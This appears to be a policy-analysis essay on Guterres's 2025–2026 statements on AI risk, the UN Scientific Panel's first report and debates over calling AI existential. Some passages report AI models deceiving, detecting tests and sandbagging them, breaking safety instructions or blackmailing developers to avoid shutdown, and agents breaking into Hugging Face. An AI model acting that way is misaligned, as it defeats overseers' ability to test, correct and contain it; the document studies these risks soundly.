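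His proposals were more practical and put safety first. He asked for common ways to test the most advanced systems and to assign responsibility for them. He also proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge for any system a child can access. Companies would have to test it for child safety under independent oversight, stop it from producing sexual images of children, and make it connect a child in distress with a real person. He gave his clearest example of accountability when he said that, if a child is harmed, the answer must never be "the algorithm did it", meaning that a company cannot blame its own product.

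He also repeated his call for a ban on killer robots and said they were his "main concern". L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026) reported this as meaning that military AI worried him more than anything else about the technology. But he made the remark just after turning from civilian to military AI, so he may have meant only that killer robots were his main concern among the military uses.

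### Who came to the Global Dialogue

Guterres told the meeting that 193 nations were stepping through an open door together, but 163 countries sent delegations, according to the co-chairs' summary as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The summary also puts attendance at more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers.

The United States took part at working level, through a White House science adviser who talked about adoption and economic growth, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They also report that six months of consultations before the session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries to develop and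 use AI themselves) first. Most of the other groups, which included companies, academics and civil society, put safety first.

Many governments in the General Assembly were more afraid of missing out on AI than of losing control of it. A Secretary-General who wanted their votes and money had good reason to talk about computing power and skills, as Guterres did in Paris and New Delhi. He still put safety before capacity in Geneva.

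The Dialogue produced a summary of the discussion but no binding rules. A second session is due in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues note that the Assembly has not yet mandated any meeting after that.

### Shanghai, eleven days later

On 17 July Guterres spoke at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, Guterres (2026) said AI could be humanity's "greatest opportunity in the 21st century" and "could also become one of its greatest risks". He described that risk only as greater inequality and wider divides in income, opportunity and security. He did not mention runaway speed, an experiment without consent, machines that decide or a last generation.

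His first priority was now capacity, and his second was safety. In Geneva he had said that people must make the final decision in justice, healthcare and policing, but in Shanghai he asked only that they keep control over "every life-and-death decision", which leaves out most of what courts and police do. He again demanded proof that AI is safe before it reaches children, but he did not mention killer robots or call for a ban.

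He also praised his Chinese hosts. He described President Xi Jinping's 2023 initiative on AI governance as a strong message of commitment and leadership, and called China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success". China used the conference to found its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the agreement, according to Tanner and colleagues. Guterres had come partly to witness the signing, as the Chinese foreign ministry noted in *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026). He called the new organisation the "natural development" of Xi's initiative, although it could become a rival to the UN's own forum. He did say, as he had elsewhere, that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, but he did not mention that China is one of those countries.

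Guterres used his harshest language with the business leaders in Davos, some of whom ran or financed the companies he was criticising. In New Delhi his tone changed from one day to the next with the same host. It would therefore be too simple to say that he told each audience what it wanted to hear. He used his strongest word at the start of these eighteen months and did not repeat it, but he gave his fullest description of the danger near the end, so his alarm did not grow steadily either.

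New evidence can explain part of this. By July 2026 AI agents were doing things on their own that they could not do in early 2025, and the Scientific Panel had just reported, so Guterres had better grounds for talking about machines that make decisions. But that evidence did not change between 6 and 17 July, and the softer speech in Shanghai probably had more to do with where he gave it.

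## Summer 2026: the evidence from the UN's scientific panel and the alarm from developers

When Guterres called AI an existential concern in Davos in January 2025, the UN had no scientific body that could support or contradict him. By mid-September 2026 it had one, which had published its first report eleven weeks earlier. OpenAI's agents had also broken into another company's systems, and Guterres said that people who build AI were themselves raising the alarm.

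### Forty experts and two co-chairs

The August 2025 resolution required Guterres to hold an open call with published criteria and recommend forty members for the UN General Assembly to appoint. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve. Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and had to keep doing so if appointed.

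The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the panel, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). The United Nations record of the meeting shows that the Assembly approved Guterres's list of 40 on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about seventy states did not vote. Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries, regretted that the Assembly had held a vote at all. The members come from 37 countries, and two are American despite Washington's opposition.

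Since Guterres drew up the list, a hostile government could say that he had picked people who would support his case. The members elected the co-chairs themselves, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, as the resolution required. They chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist who runs Rappler and shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Ressa had warned for a decade about what disinformation does to democracy.

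Both already had views on the subject. But they needed the agreement of a large and varied group, and Ressa said at the launch that such a group doesn't "drift toward the most alarming claim", because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation (United Nations transcript, 2026).

### What the panel may say

The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so its members can describe a danger but are not supposed to tell governments how to respond. This frustrated reporters at the launch, and Al Jazeera's Gabriel Elizondo asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. Only the night before, the US government had restored access to two of Anthropic's models after taking them off the market.

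Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. An AFP reporter objected that the UN's climate panel had spent decades describing the science and that this had not worked. Bengio replied that governments had the Global Dialogue for deciding policy, and that people distort the truth when they mix it with their preferences, as in the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries.

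This division of labour suited Guterres, who could draw the political conclusions himself, but the panel did not keep to it perfectly. Its members wrote that the Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, "may help", and called a UN-based platform for talks with developers "one promising option". Those are mild policy preferences, and they are close to his own. The UN's digital office also coordinates the panel's secretariat, although the editors answer to the panel on content.

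The Assembly also limited the panel to non-military uses of AI, so its members could not assess killer robots, which Guterres had called his main concern in Geneva, or the use of AI in nuclear command.

### How the panel wrote its report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. The members had met once in person, for three days, and more than sixty times online. Ressa said the writing took about a month and a half and the report's figures went up to May. The members reviewed existing research, did no experiments, and had not yet consulted widely with outside experts.

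The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member had to endorse every point. Ressa made a stronger claim, calling it "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If she is right, most members privately worry more than the text suggests, but the published evidence cannot show that.

The AI panel used no scale like the one the climate panel uses to grade its confidence in its main findings. When its members write that something "may" happen, a reader can't tell whether they consider it likely or merely possible.

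### Speed, power and present harms

The panel is most confident about the pace of progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in sixteen months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months, or growing three- to eightfold each year.

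The findings on computer security come closer than high scores to showing that a system is dangerous. Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Firefox's developers, working with advanced models, fixed 423 security bugs in the browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. People can use this ability to find flaws either to repair software or to break into it.

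AI was also speeding up AI development. Developers reportedly used it to write 75 per cent of their new code. In one set of research engineering tasks, AI agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, but the agents' success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. The panel described these results as a minimum because models had improved since the tests.

A few companies and countries control most AI development. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. Private firms produced 91 per cent of the notable models of 2025. The panel's members pointed out that companies largely design the safety tests for their own products and choose which results to show governments.

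Some of the harm had already happened. The panel cites an estimate that people had manipulated images of 1.2 million children in eleven countries into sexualised deepfakes, and it links chatbots that flatter and agree with their users to several deaths. These harms are serious whether or not AI could escape human control, but they do not threaten humanity's survival, and better evidence about them would not change that.

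### "Either on its own or due to malicious users"

Bengio gave the starkest warning of the launch in the United Nations press release of 1 July, and it does not appear in the report. He said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI won't do "catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". UNRIC's timeline attributes the warning to the whole panel, dates it to June, and words it as a claim that AI *could* cause such harm.

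Bengio's version is more careful, but a scientist can truthfully say that nobody can guarantee the safety of something even when its risk is tiny. Regulators do not require an absolute guarantee for a new medicine or aircraft, but they do require independent evidence that the risk is low. The panel's members noted that AI has no comparable standardised outside assessment. The missing guarantee is therefore more worrying than it would be for a well-tested product, though it does not establish how large the risk is.

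The panel says in its report that the gap between fast-improving AI capabilities and the methods for managing their risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It gives two examples, a malicious novice who uses AI for fraud, cyberattacks or biotechnology, and highly autonomous AI, which the panel says there are no reliable methods of keeping under control. The main text does not define "catastrophic" or use the words "existential" or "extinction".

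### Models that deceive and recognise tests

The panel calls a model deceptive if it systematically misleads people or other systems about what it knows, plans or can do, even without consciousness or malice. The panel wrote that researchers increasingly observe deception in practice, and that AI systems in the laboratory have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

They also reported that models may detect when someone is testing them. Together, the two abilities could defeat a safety test. Suppose a company will withhold any model that can do a certain dangerous task. A model that detects the test could deliberately do badly, whether or not a person told it to. The company would then release the model, believing it couldn't do the task.

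This is the panel's strongest evidence for a future loss of control, because it weakens the method people would use to detect one in advance. Researchers are working on remedies. One is to read a model's written reasoning, which works only if that reasoning is faithful to what the model does. Another is to train a detector on the model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest, but outside evaluators can use this only if companies give them deeper access.

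Some of the panel's claims are stronger than the sources it cites for them. The panel cites a 2024 survey on models that lie to avoid a shutdown, and a 2015 paper on the lack of reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems. A paper from 2015 can't show that nobody has found a method since. Bengio did say at the launch that there were still no known technical guarantees that AI would follow instructions, and he is in a good position to know. The panel's discussion of alignment, the problem of making AI act on human goals, cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose chair was also Bengio, so governments should not treat the two reports as independent evidence on that point.

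### Where the evidence is thin

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including some of AI's economic effects. Employment among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by about 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect. Another subject is the potentially catastrophic use of AI to make biological weapons. Studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise needed, but the panel calls the actual extent of this risk "poorly understood".

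The list omits loss of control, which is odd because the size of that risk is at least as uncertain as the effect on jobs. The panel says only that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and does not estimate how large it was to begin with.

Researchers also disagree about how capable AI will become. Bengio told reporters that some believed progress had reached a plateau. He saw no evidence of one but accepted that companies could stall the next month. Others feared that AI would soon design its own successors, each better at designing AI than the last. Some people in the companies thought this might be eighteen months to two years away. Bengio called himself "agnostic" and said his role was to warn that it could happen and that the world was not ready.

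The panel responds to such uncertainty with what it calls the evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence to act, but by the time they have it, acting may be too late. This is a good argument against demanding proof of a catastrophe beforehand. But it could also justify haste about almost any new technology, so it is persuasive only where there is some reason to expect irreversible harm. Ressa acknowledged that policy made without evidence also fails.

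### The incidents

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which makes it hard to dismiss misbehaving agents as a product of artificial experiments. But the break-in is much better evidence of poor containment than of a machine that could resist humanity.

Companies had also disclosed attacks that people carried out with AI. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had disrupted what it called the first reported cyber-espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Such cases support the second half of Bengio's sentence, about malicious users. They provide little evidence about the first half, because an agent that breaks into a computer for a spy may be doing just what the spy asked.

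### Who was sounding the alarm

At his press conference on 16 September, Guterres said of AI that "a growing number of those building it are sounding the alarm", warning that development was racing ahead of people's understanding of the risks. He said some wanted a pause and many wanted guardrails. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he named no company, researcher or open letter. AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026) likewise describes those sounding the alarm as people on the front lines of the technology.

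In June 2023 he had cited a published sentence with a list of signatories. This time listeners could not check from his words how fast the number was growing, or tell whether he meant chief executives, staff researchers or people who had left. He also did not say that these developers feared extinction. Someone who wants guardrails may be worried about cyberattacks or about children, and may strongly oppose a pause.

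The companies' behaviour is easier to check. The leading developers had set risk thresholds above which they would restrict a model, and by the spring some had begun restricting models. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos to selected organisations because it could hack other people's software. Hacking can do immense damage without being an existential threat. Withholding a valuable product is a more convincing sign of concern than a statement, although scarcity can also be good publicity. The companies define the thresholds themselves, and no outsider verifies them.

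Bengio said AI companies were worried about biological risks. He was concerned that they were already using their unreleased models to write the code for the next ones.

### Türk's warning of 7 September

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, used the word "existential" nine days before Guterres did. In a speech to the Human Rights Council in Geneva, he sided with "industry insiders" who fear that advanced AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity", according to Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026). Guterres also relied on people in the industry, but he did not explicitly adopt their view as Türk did.

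Raja (2026) reports in *UN*, an article for the Third World Network, that Türk said AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful". Türk called for "cast-iron guarantees" of safety before it was too late, and said he would write to AI companies to urge them to reduce the risks. He also wanted the countries that host AI or supply its makers to agree on red lines, with independent verification.

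He did not explain how any of this would endanger humanity as a whole. When reporters asked, his spokeswoman said that failures of powerful AI could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, and pointed to the Hugging Face incident, according to Michael West Media. A country can recover from a power cut, and even from the loss of its democracy, so his office's explanation supported a weaker claim than the one in his speech.

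Türk's demand for a cast-iron guarantee was also hard to reconcile with the panel's findings. If scientists have no way to guarantee that advanced AI will obey instructions, companies cannot do so by trying harder. Taken literally, his demand meant that they should stop building the most capable systems until someone finds a way, but he did not call for a halt.

### Serious or existential

The evidence from summer 2026 easily supports calling AI a serious threat, but it supports calling AI an existential threat only for a few possible outcomes, and only in the sense that nobody could rule them out.

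Four things would have to happen in turn for a loss of control to meet the research definition. AI would have to become much more capable than it was in mid-2026. Some systems would have to act against the people responsible for them, and tests and monitoring would have to miss it. Finally, people would have to fail to regain control, permanently and across the world. The panel had strong evidence that capabilities were rising, and real but mostly experimental evidence for the second and third steps. It had no evidence that the fourth would follow, and at Hugging Face people did regain control.

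A chain like this can matter even when every link is uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four steps has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all four happening is then 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. That is too low to predict a permanent disaster, but it is still a very high risk of one. If each step has a 10 per cent chance instead, the result is one in ten thousand. The panel's findings do not establish which of these is closer to the truth, so two people can accept the whole report and still disagree about whether to call the threat "existential".

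Someone using AI maliciously could also cause an existential catastrophe, most plausibly with an engineered disease. But the disease would have to kill nearly everyone or prevent any recovery. The panel could not say under what conditions AI might lead to a deliberate pandemic of any size.

The panel also warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture", a danger that Guterres could have cited and that doesn't require AI to escape human control. Such a capture would be existential in Ord's sense if nobody could ever undo it. The panel gives good evidence of the concentration and of AI's use in mass surveillance, but no evidence that a regime built on them would last forever.

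## 16 and 17 September 2026: AI named as one of three existential threats

When Guterres met reporters in New York on 16 September, the heads of several AI companies and the US president were already arguing publicly about whether AI could destroy humanity.

The warnings came from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned the week before, partly because, he said, AI developers sincerely thought their technology "could kill us all" before the end of the decade, as Slodkowski (2026) reported for Reuters in *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down*. That same week Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on his website that developers had to improve their models more slowly, according to the Norwegian news report *FN-sjefen slår KI-alarm* (Digi.no). He thought progress would still feel fast, and he feared humanity might lose control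 of the technology without a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also said development needed to slow.

Donald Trump disagreed. On Sunday 13 September he said the government could introduce safeguards, but that very negative forces were raising things that were not going to happen. The next day he wrote on Truth Social, "I am the Hoax Buster", and called the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World" a hoax (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026). He compared such fears to warnings about climate change. He also called himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

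These claims are hard to reconcile, because a hoax wouldn't require guardrails. Trump also said that the United States already had guardrails it could use to regulate and prosecute AI companies. The most charitable reading is that he thought existing law could deal with ordinary misconduct and that the risk of extinction was imaginary.

He also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation, as Stan (2026) reported in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. One possible reason is that a large company can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small competitor. But the large companies disagreed. On the day of the press conference, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta distanced his company from the calls for a slowdown and said that every AI company had to make sure its own technology was safe.

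### What Guterres told reporters

Guterres spent nearly half of his remarks on AI. He began with its potential to speed up development, improve education and health systems, and help countries withstand climate change. He then turned to the developers' warning that AI was advancing faster than people's understanding of its risks, and said the world must not ignore that warning. AsiaOne reported that he was referring to Amodei's proposal for companies and governments to coordinate a slowdown.

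Guterres said that the first responsibility of any government is to protect its citizens, and that this includes protecting them from AI. National action was therefore essential, but he thought it would not be enough because AI and its risks cross borders.

The argument does not establish that the danger is real, which Trump denied, and a government has a duty to protect people only from real dangers. Guterres relied on the developers' testimony for this point and offered no evidence of his own, though he mentioned the Scientific Panel as a source for future discussions. Slodkowski wrote that the remarks put Guterres at odds with Trump, but none of the remarks in the Reuters story mentions Trump.

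He then warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety". In such a race, one developer shortens its safety tests to release a model sooner, and its competitors do the same to keep up. All of them end up testing less, and none gains a lasting lead.

Guterres presented the three threats as a reason for countries to work together. He said international cooperation was "more necessary than ever" at a time when the world "faces three existential threats", which he listed as runaway AI, the climate crisis and "the intolerable deepening of inequalities" (Xinhua). He did not explain how any of them might end human existence.

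He came closest to describing the harm when he answered questions. He said the countries with the most advanced AI should establish contact, exchange information and agree on some common guardrails, to avoid a race that could one day lead to "a gigantic disaster at global level". Even such a disaster might not be existential as researchers use the term, since humanity might recover.

The first part of his request was more likely to be met than Trump's posts suggested. Reuters had reported that lower-level American and Chinese officials planned to meet in mid-September, shortly before President Xi's visit to Washington, to discuss the risks of AI.

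A reporter asked whether the coming week, with leaders from 193 countries due in New York, would be the perfect opportunity for a summit on AI. Guterres replied that there was no time to prepare one properly. He said a serious summit would make "full sense at the right moment" and had to include governments, companies, scientists and civil society. His reason for waiting was sensible, but the delay meant that Guterres, who had the power to convene the summit, would probably leave office before it took place.

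### Why he thought isolated pauses would fail

Guterres, who did not ask for a pause, warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, in Xinhua's paraphrase. The UN's news report, which Global Issues carried, explains "isolated" as limited to a few countries. Guterres added that anyone who believes AI development should slow when the risks become too great needs "more than good intentions".

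In June 2023 Guterres had dismissed a pause because everything could go on as before once it ended. In 2026 he objected that some developers would never stop. The second objection is easier to answer, since governments could in principle bring more countries into a pause and send inspectors.

A simple model shows when that would work. Suppose that two countries must each decide whether to pause, and give the outcomes invented scores. A country scores 4 if both pause, 3 if it continues while the other pauses, 1 if both continue, and 0 if it pauses alone. Let q be the probability that the other country pauses. Then

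value of pausing = 4q

value of continuing = 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q

Pausing is better only if q is greater than one half. Both countries prefer a joint pause to any other outcome, but each will continue if it doubts that the other will pause. Inspection can solve this by giving each a reason to expect the other to comply.

If getting ahead of a paused rival is worth 5 instead of 3, continuing is worth 1 + 4q, which is always more than the 4q from pausing. Inspection alone no longer helps, because each country wants to cheat even when it is certain that the other will not. The countries would also need a penalty for cheating.

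Guterres's argument assumes something like the first case, in which countries fear the same disaster and mainly lack trust. Trump said China would benefit from the doubts about AI, which is closer to the second case. Who is right depends partly on how dangerous governments think AI is, because a country has little to gain from winning the race if it expects the winner to lose control along with everyone else.

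Guterres may also have been too critical of partial pauses. If the few leading companies paused for six months, followers who learn from their work might slow down too, and safety researchers would gain some time. But the benefit would shrink as the followers caught up. Amodei had proposed a coordinated slowdown, so the two men were closer on this point than Guterres's warning might suggest.

### The interview of 17 September

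The next day Guterres gave the Associated Press the interview in which he spoke of his two powers. The agency reported that he was warning world leaders that they faced "at least three existential problems": runaway AI, galloping climate change and escalating inequality, which was becoming "a serious driver of instability and conflict". The whole passage is in the agency's words, so "at least" is weak evidence that he deliberately left room for a fourth.

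Guterres called AI "a universal problem" and said that countries developing it at "a higher capacity" should exchange information, establish mechanisms for transparency and have some guardrails. Ideally, he said, they would also help set up a "multilateral mechanism to guarantee that risks can be avoided".

On 16 September Guterres had asked the leading countries to talk to one another, and he now added the hope that their talks would grow into something wider. Starting with them is realistic, because an agreement without the countries that have the most advanced AI would achieve little. But it also gives those countries the first say over rules for everyone else, which is in tension with his insistence that a summit must include everybody.

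He did not say who would run the mechanism or whether it could inspect a company. The word "guarantee" is also too strong, because inspectors can check that a developer has run the agreed tests but cannot make those tests reliable. The Scientific Panel had already reported that models may recognise when they are being tested.

Another part of the interview gives a reason to doubt that the mechanism would come about. Guterres said many countries were asking, "If superpowers can violate the law, why can't we?" The agency cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the American attacks on Iran as examples of powerful countries flouting international law. The UN Charter binds both Russia and the United States. A government that disregards the Charter is unlikely to feel more constrained by a new AI arrangement, unless it thinks the arrangement protects its survival.

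On 23 November, Guterres called on the international community to develop a mechanism within the next year for limiting the risks of AI, according to *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a report on the Greek news site iefimerida.gr. His successor will be in office for nearly all of that year.

### Three different kinds of danger

The three items on the list are existential in different senses, and inequality hardly fits the research sense at all.

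Runaway AI fits that sense only if the resulting harm is worldwide and permanent. Five days after the press conference, the Scientific Panel published its brief on losing control of AI agents. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) summarised the brief as a warning of a "slight but real potential" for catastrophic and irreversible harm. A slight risk can still qualify as existential because the research definition sets no minimum probability.

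Climate change is existential in the political sense for countries that may disappear under the sea, but the case is weaker for humanity as a whole. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century was about one in a thousand from climate change and one in ten from AI that does not share human goals. Many researchers would dispute these estimates. So far, climate change has done far more damage than runaway AI.

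Guterres objected to inequality on moral grounds, calling its deepening "intolerable", and the Associated Press reported that he also worried about the conflict it causes. Neither concern makes inequality in itself a threat to human survival. Governments know how to reduce it, for example through taxes and public services, and acting late can still do some good. If people lose control of AI, they might not get a second chance, and nobody yet has a reliable technical method of preventing that loss.

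Ord has a better term for what inequality does. He calls something an existential risk factor if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one. Its contribution is the difference between two probabilities:

P(catastrophe | inequality as it is) − P(catastrophe | inequality as low as it could be)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first is 10 per cent and the second is 9. Inequality would then add one percentage point to the total risk, and that point alone is ten times Ord's figure for climate change. Inequality could therefore be important as a factor, but one would have to show that unequal societies are more likely to start wars, to elect leaders who reject cooperation, or to neglect the safety of their technology. Guterres asserted a link between inequality and conflict but did not explain how it could threaten human survival.

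The three threats also overlap. Guterres had said for years that AI would widen the gap between rich and poor, and in January he had used AI as his example of the power of billionaires. If a few companies come to control most of the economy through AI, that harm belongs under both the first threat and the third, so adding up the three threats would count it twice.

The list makes more sense as a political programme. AI alarms some of the richest countries, climate change alarms island states, and inequality concerns nearly every developing country. The day after the press conference, the American progressive news site Common Dreams ran *Not Just AI and Climate—Inequality Also an 'Existential' Threat* (2026). People who campaign against inequality had reason to welcome a label that ranks it with threats to human survival. But a listener who thinks "existential" is an exaggeration for inequality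 may discount the word for AI too.

Trump had also compared AI with climate change two days earlier, but to discredit warnings about AI. He expected people who distrust climate warnings to distrust AI warnings too, whereas Guterres's list is most persuasive to people who accept both. Neither comparison is evidence of how dangerous AI is. Scientists have measured the planet's warming for many decades, but estimates of the risk from future AI still depend largely on argument about systems that do not exist.

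### Why war is missing

The absence of war is odd, because Guterres featured it prominently in earlier lists. Conflict was one of his four ills in January 2025. In *Secretary-General's press conference following the start of the 80th Session*, held a year before this one, he spoke of "Conflicts raging" alongside an overheating planet, technologies without guardrails and widening inequalities. In January 2026, he described a world "brimming with conflict, impunity, inequality and unpredictability", according to UN News' *UN chief warns of a world in chaos* (2026).

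At the press conference, Guterres also demanded a ceasefire in Ukraine, described the suffering in Gaza, and said that de-escalation in the Middle East must be "priority one, priority two and priority three". So his list of three existential threats was not a ranking of what he thought most urgent.

Guterres gave no reason for leaving war out, but two seem plausible. He may have wanted to list slow, worldwide trends that no country could stop alone, whereas a war has particular parties who could end it. He may also have been looking for subjects on which the UN could still achieve something. He admitted the next day that it had no leverage over Ukraine or the Middle East, but rules for AI were still mostly unwritten.

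Neither reason explains the omission of nuclear weapons well. A large nuclear war would be a worldwide disaster, and it fits researchers' definition of an existential threat much better than inequality does. Ord estimated that it poses about the same existential risk as climate change. Guterres had said in 2024 that AI was making nuclear war more likely. If he chose the threats by their danger to human survival, he should have included nuclear war.

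### The objection that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both then at Princeton University, argued against existential language about AI. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" did not mean trivial. They argued that AI would change the world over decades and that people could stay in control of it throughout.

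Their argument starts from the difference between what a model can do and what people use it for. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but companies and hospitals then have to build products around it, change how they work and satisfy regulators. This takes years in fields where mistakes can do serious harm. A system would have to work well on minor tasks before anyone gave it important ones, so serious flaws should show up early.

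Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A very capable system can do only what its access to money, machines and other people's computers allows, and its owners can limit that access, monitor the system and shut it down. They regard catastrophic misalignment (AI that pursues harmful goals of its own) as speculative. They would rather make society resilient, for instance by securing critical infrastructure, because those defences work against both human and AI attackers.

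They therefore think existential language can do harm. A government that believes AI may destroy humanity may restrict it to a few trusted companies, which would concentrate power and leave fewer people able to find and fix weaknesses. Meanwhile, job losses, surveillance, discrimination and inequality would continue.

The events of July 2026 count against the first part of this case. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect against what happens inside an AI company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests, before any customer had tried them on minor tasks. The companies were also using AI to build more AI, which requires no regulator's approval and no change in the wider economy. However, people noticed the intrusion and stopped it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of a resilient society.

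They had already conceded some of this in November 2025, in a joint essay with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect much faster change. Both sides agreed that nobody had solved alignment, and that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Their main remaining disagreement was whether it would arrive soon. A Secretary-General does not have to settle that before asking governments to prepare.

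In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from its present harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more in any case. This is good evidence about how the public reacts to headlines, but it is less informative about diplomats, who have a limited number of meetings.

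Guterres is hard to accuse of distraction, since he put inequality on the same list and had spent much of the previous two years talking about children, jobs and poor countries' access to AI. The charge of overstatement is stronger, because he called three very different dangers existential. But most of his requests do not depend on AI being an existential threat. Exchanging information, making companies more transparent and agreeing on common safety rules would be worthwhile even if AI turned out to be as normal as electricity. The existential claim matters most for slowing development down, because a slowdown would delay the medical and economic benefits for everyone, which would be hard to justify if it only avoided ordinary harms.

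## 22 September 2026: what the speech said about AI

Guterres told world leaders at the General Assembly on 22 September that the future depended on "four great tests of power". ABC News lists these as power over war and peace, the power behind climate chaos, the power that AI has unleashed, and the power that concentrates wealth and drives inequality. The last three match the threats he had named at his press conference six days earlier, and in the speech he put war back on the list.

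The new heading suits the four tests better. Inequality plainly concerns power, but it is hard to describe as a threat to human existence. Guterres brought climate change under the same heading by calling it the "most profound intergenerational power imbalance of all", since one generation is using up the future of the next. A listener could accept all four tests without believing any of them might end humanity.

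In accounts of the speech, "existential threats" is a reporter's phrase. None of Reuters, Moyo or People's Daily Online's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes Guterres as using it in the speech. The only quotation containing "existential" comes from his appeal to AI rivals to manage "shared existential risks", as Cold War rivals had done.

The press reports quote fragments of the AI passage and differ about the order of the speech. ABC News puts inequality last among the four tests, while Channel Africa's *Guterres warns humanity faces four defining tests of power* puts AI last. Moyo gives the fullest account of the passage, and Reuters quotes several of the requests most exactly.

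### From governments to companies, and from people to machines

Guterres said that power was moving in three ways. He called the shift from a few dominant states towards several "irreversible", according to ABC News. He said governments had also lost power to a few companies and individuals in an "extraordinary transfer", and that people were handing more and more power to machines. *Guterres Warns World Faces Four Defining Tests of Power* (Mahmud, 2026) describes this last change as the growing role of AI and autonomous weapons in decisions that only humans used to make.

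AI contributes to all three. According to Moyo, Guterres said that territory, industry and finance shaped the balance of power in the past, and that data, computing capacity and algorithms increasingly do so now. He called this new power "highly-concentrated" and said it was "racing ahead of our ability to understand its full consequences".

These transfers may need different remedies. If a company gains power at a government's expense, a parliament can take some of it back by passing a law. When a hospital hands a decision to a machine, no other person necessarily gains anything, and the hospital can take the decision back only while the machine still follows instructions and someone on the staff still knows how to decide.

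A remedy for one risk can also worsen another. If engineers learned to make AI perfectly obedient, people would no longer be losing power to machines, but the few companies that owned the machines might become more powerful than ever. If governments broke up the leading companies, power would be less concentrated, but a dozen developers might race harder than three and spend less time on safety.

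Guterres relied on governments to fix these problems, although he had just said that they were losing power. That loss is less serious for the United States, which had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market that summer and later allowed them back. A government without a leading AI company on its territory has much less leverage. It can keep a product out of its market, but it cannot easily inspect a laboratory in California or Beijing.

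### Technology without accountability

Guterres's central claim was that the danger is "technology without accountability", not technology itself. He also named a lack of oversight and transparency.

Guterres did not say whether the danger arises when any one of these three is absent or only when all three are. If one absence is enough, a company's AI is dangerous when no outsider can order the company to stop, even if it publishes all its safety tests and can be sued for any damage.

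That stricter reading makes more sense, because the three depend on one another. A court cannot hold a company responsible for a decision if nobody can find out how the company or its system made it. If there is transparency but no accountability, the public may learn what went wrong but be unable to do anything about it.

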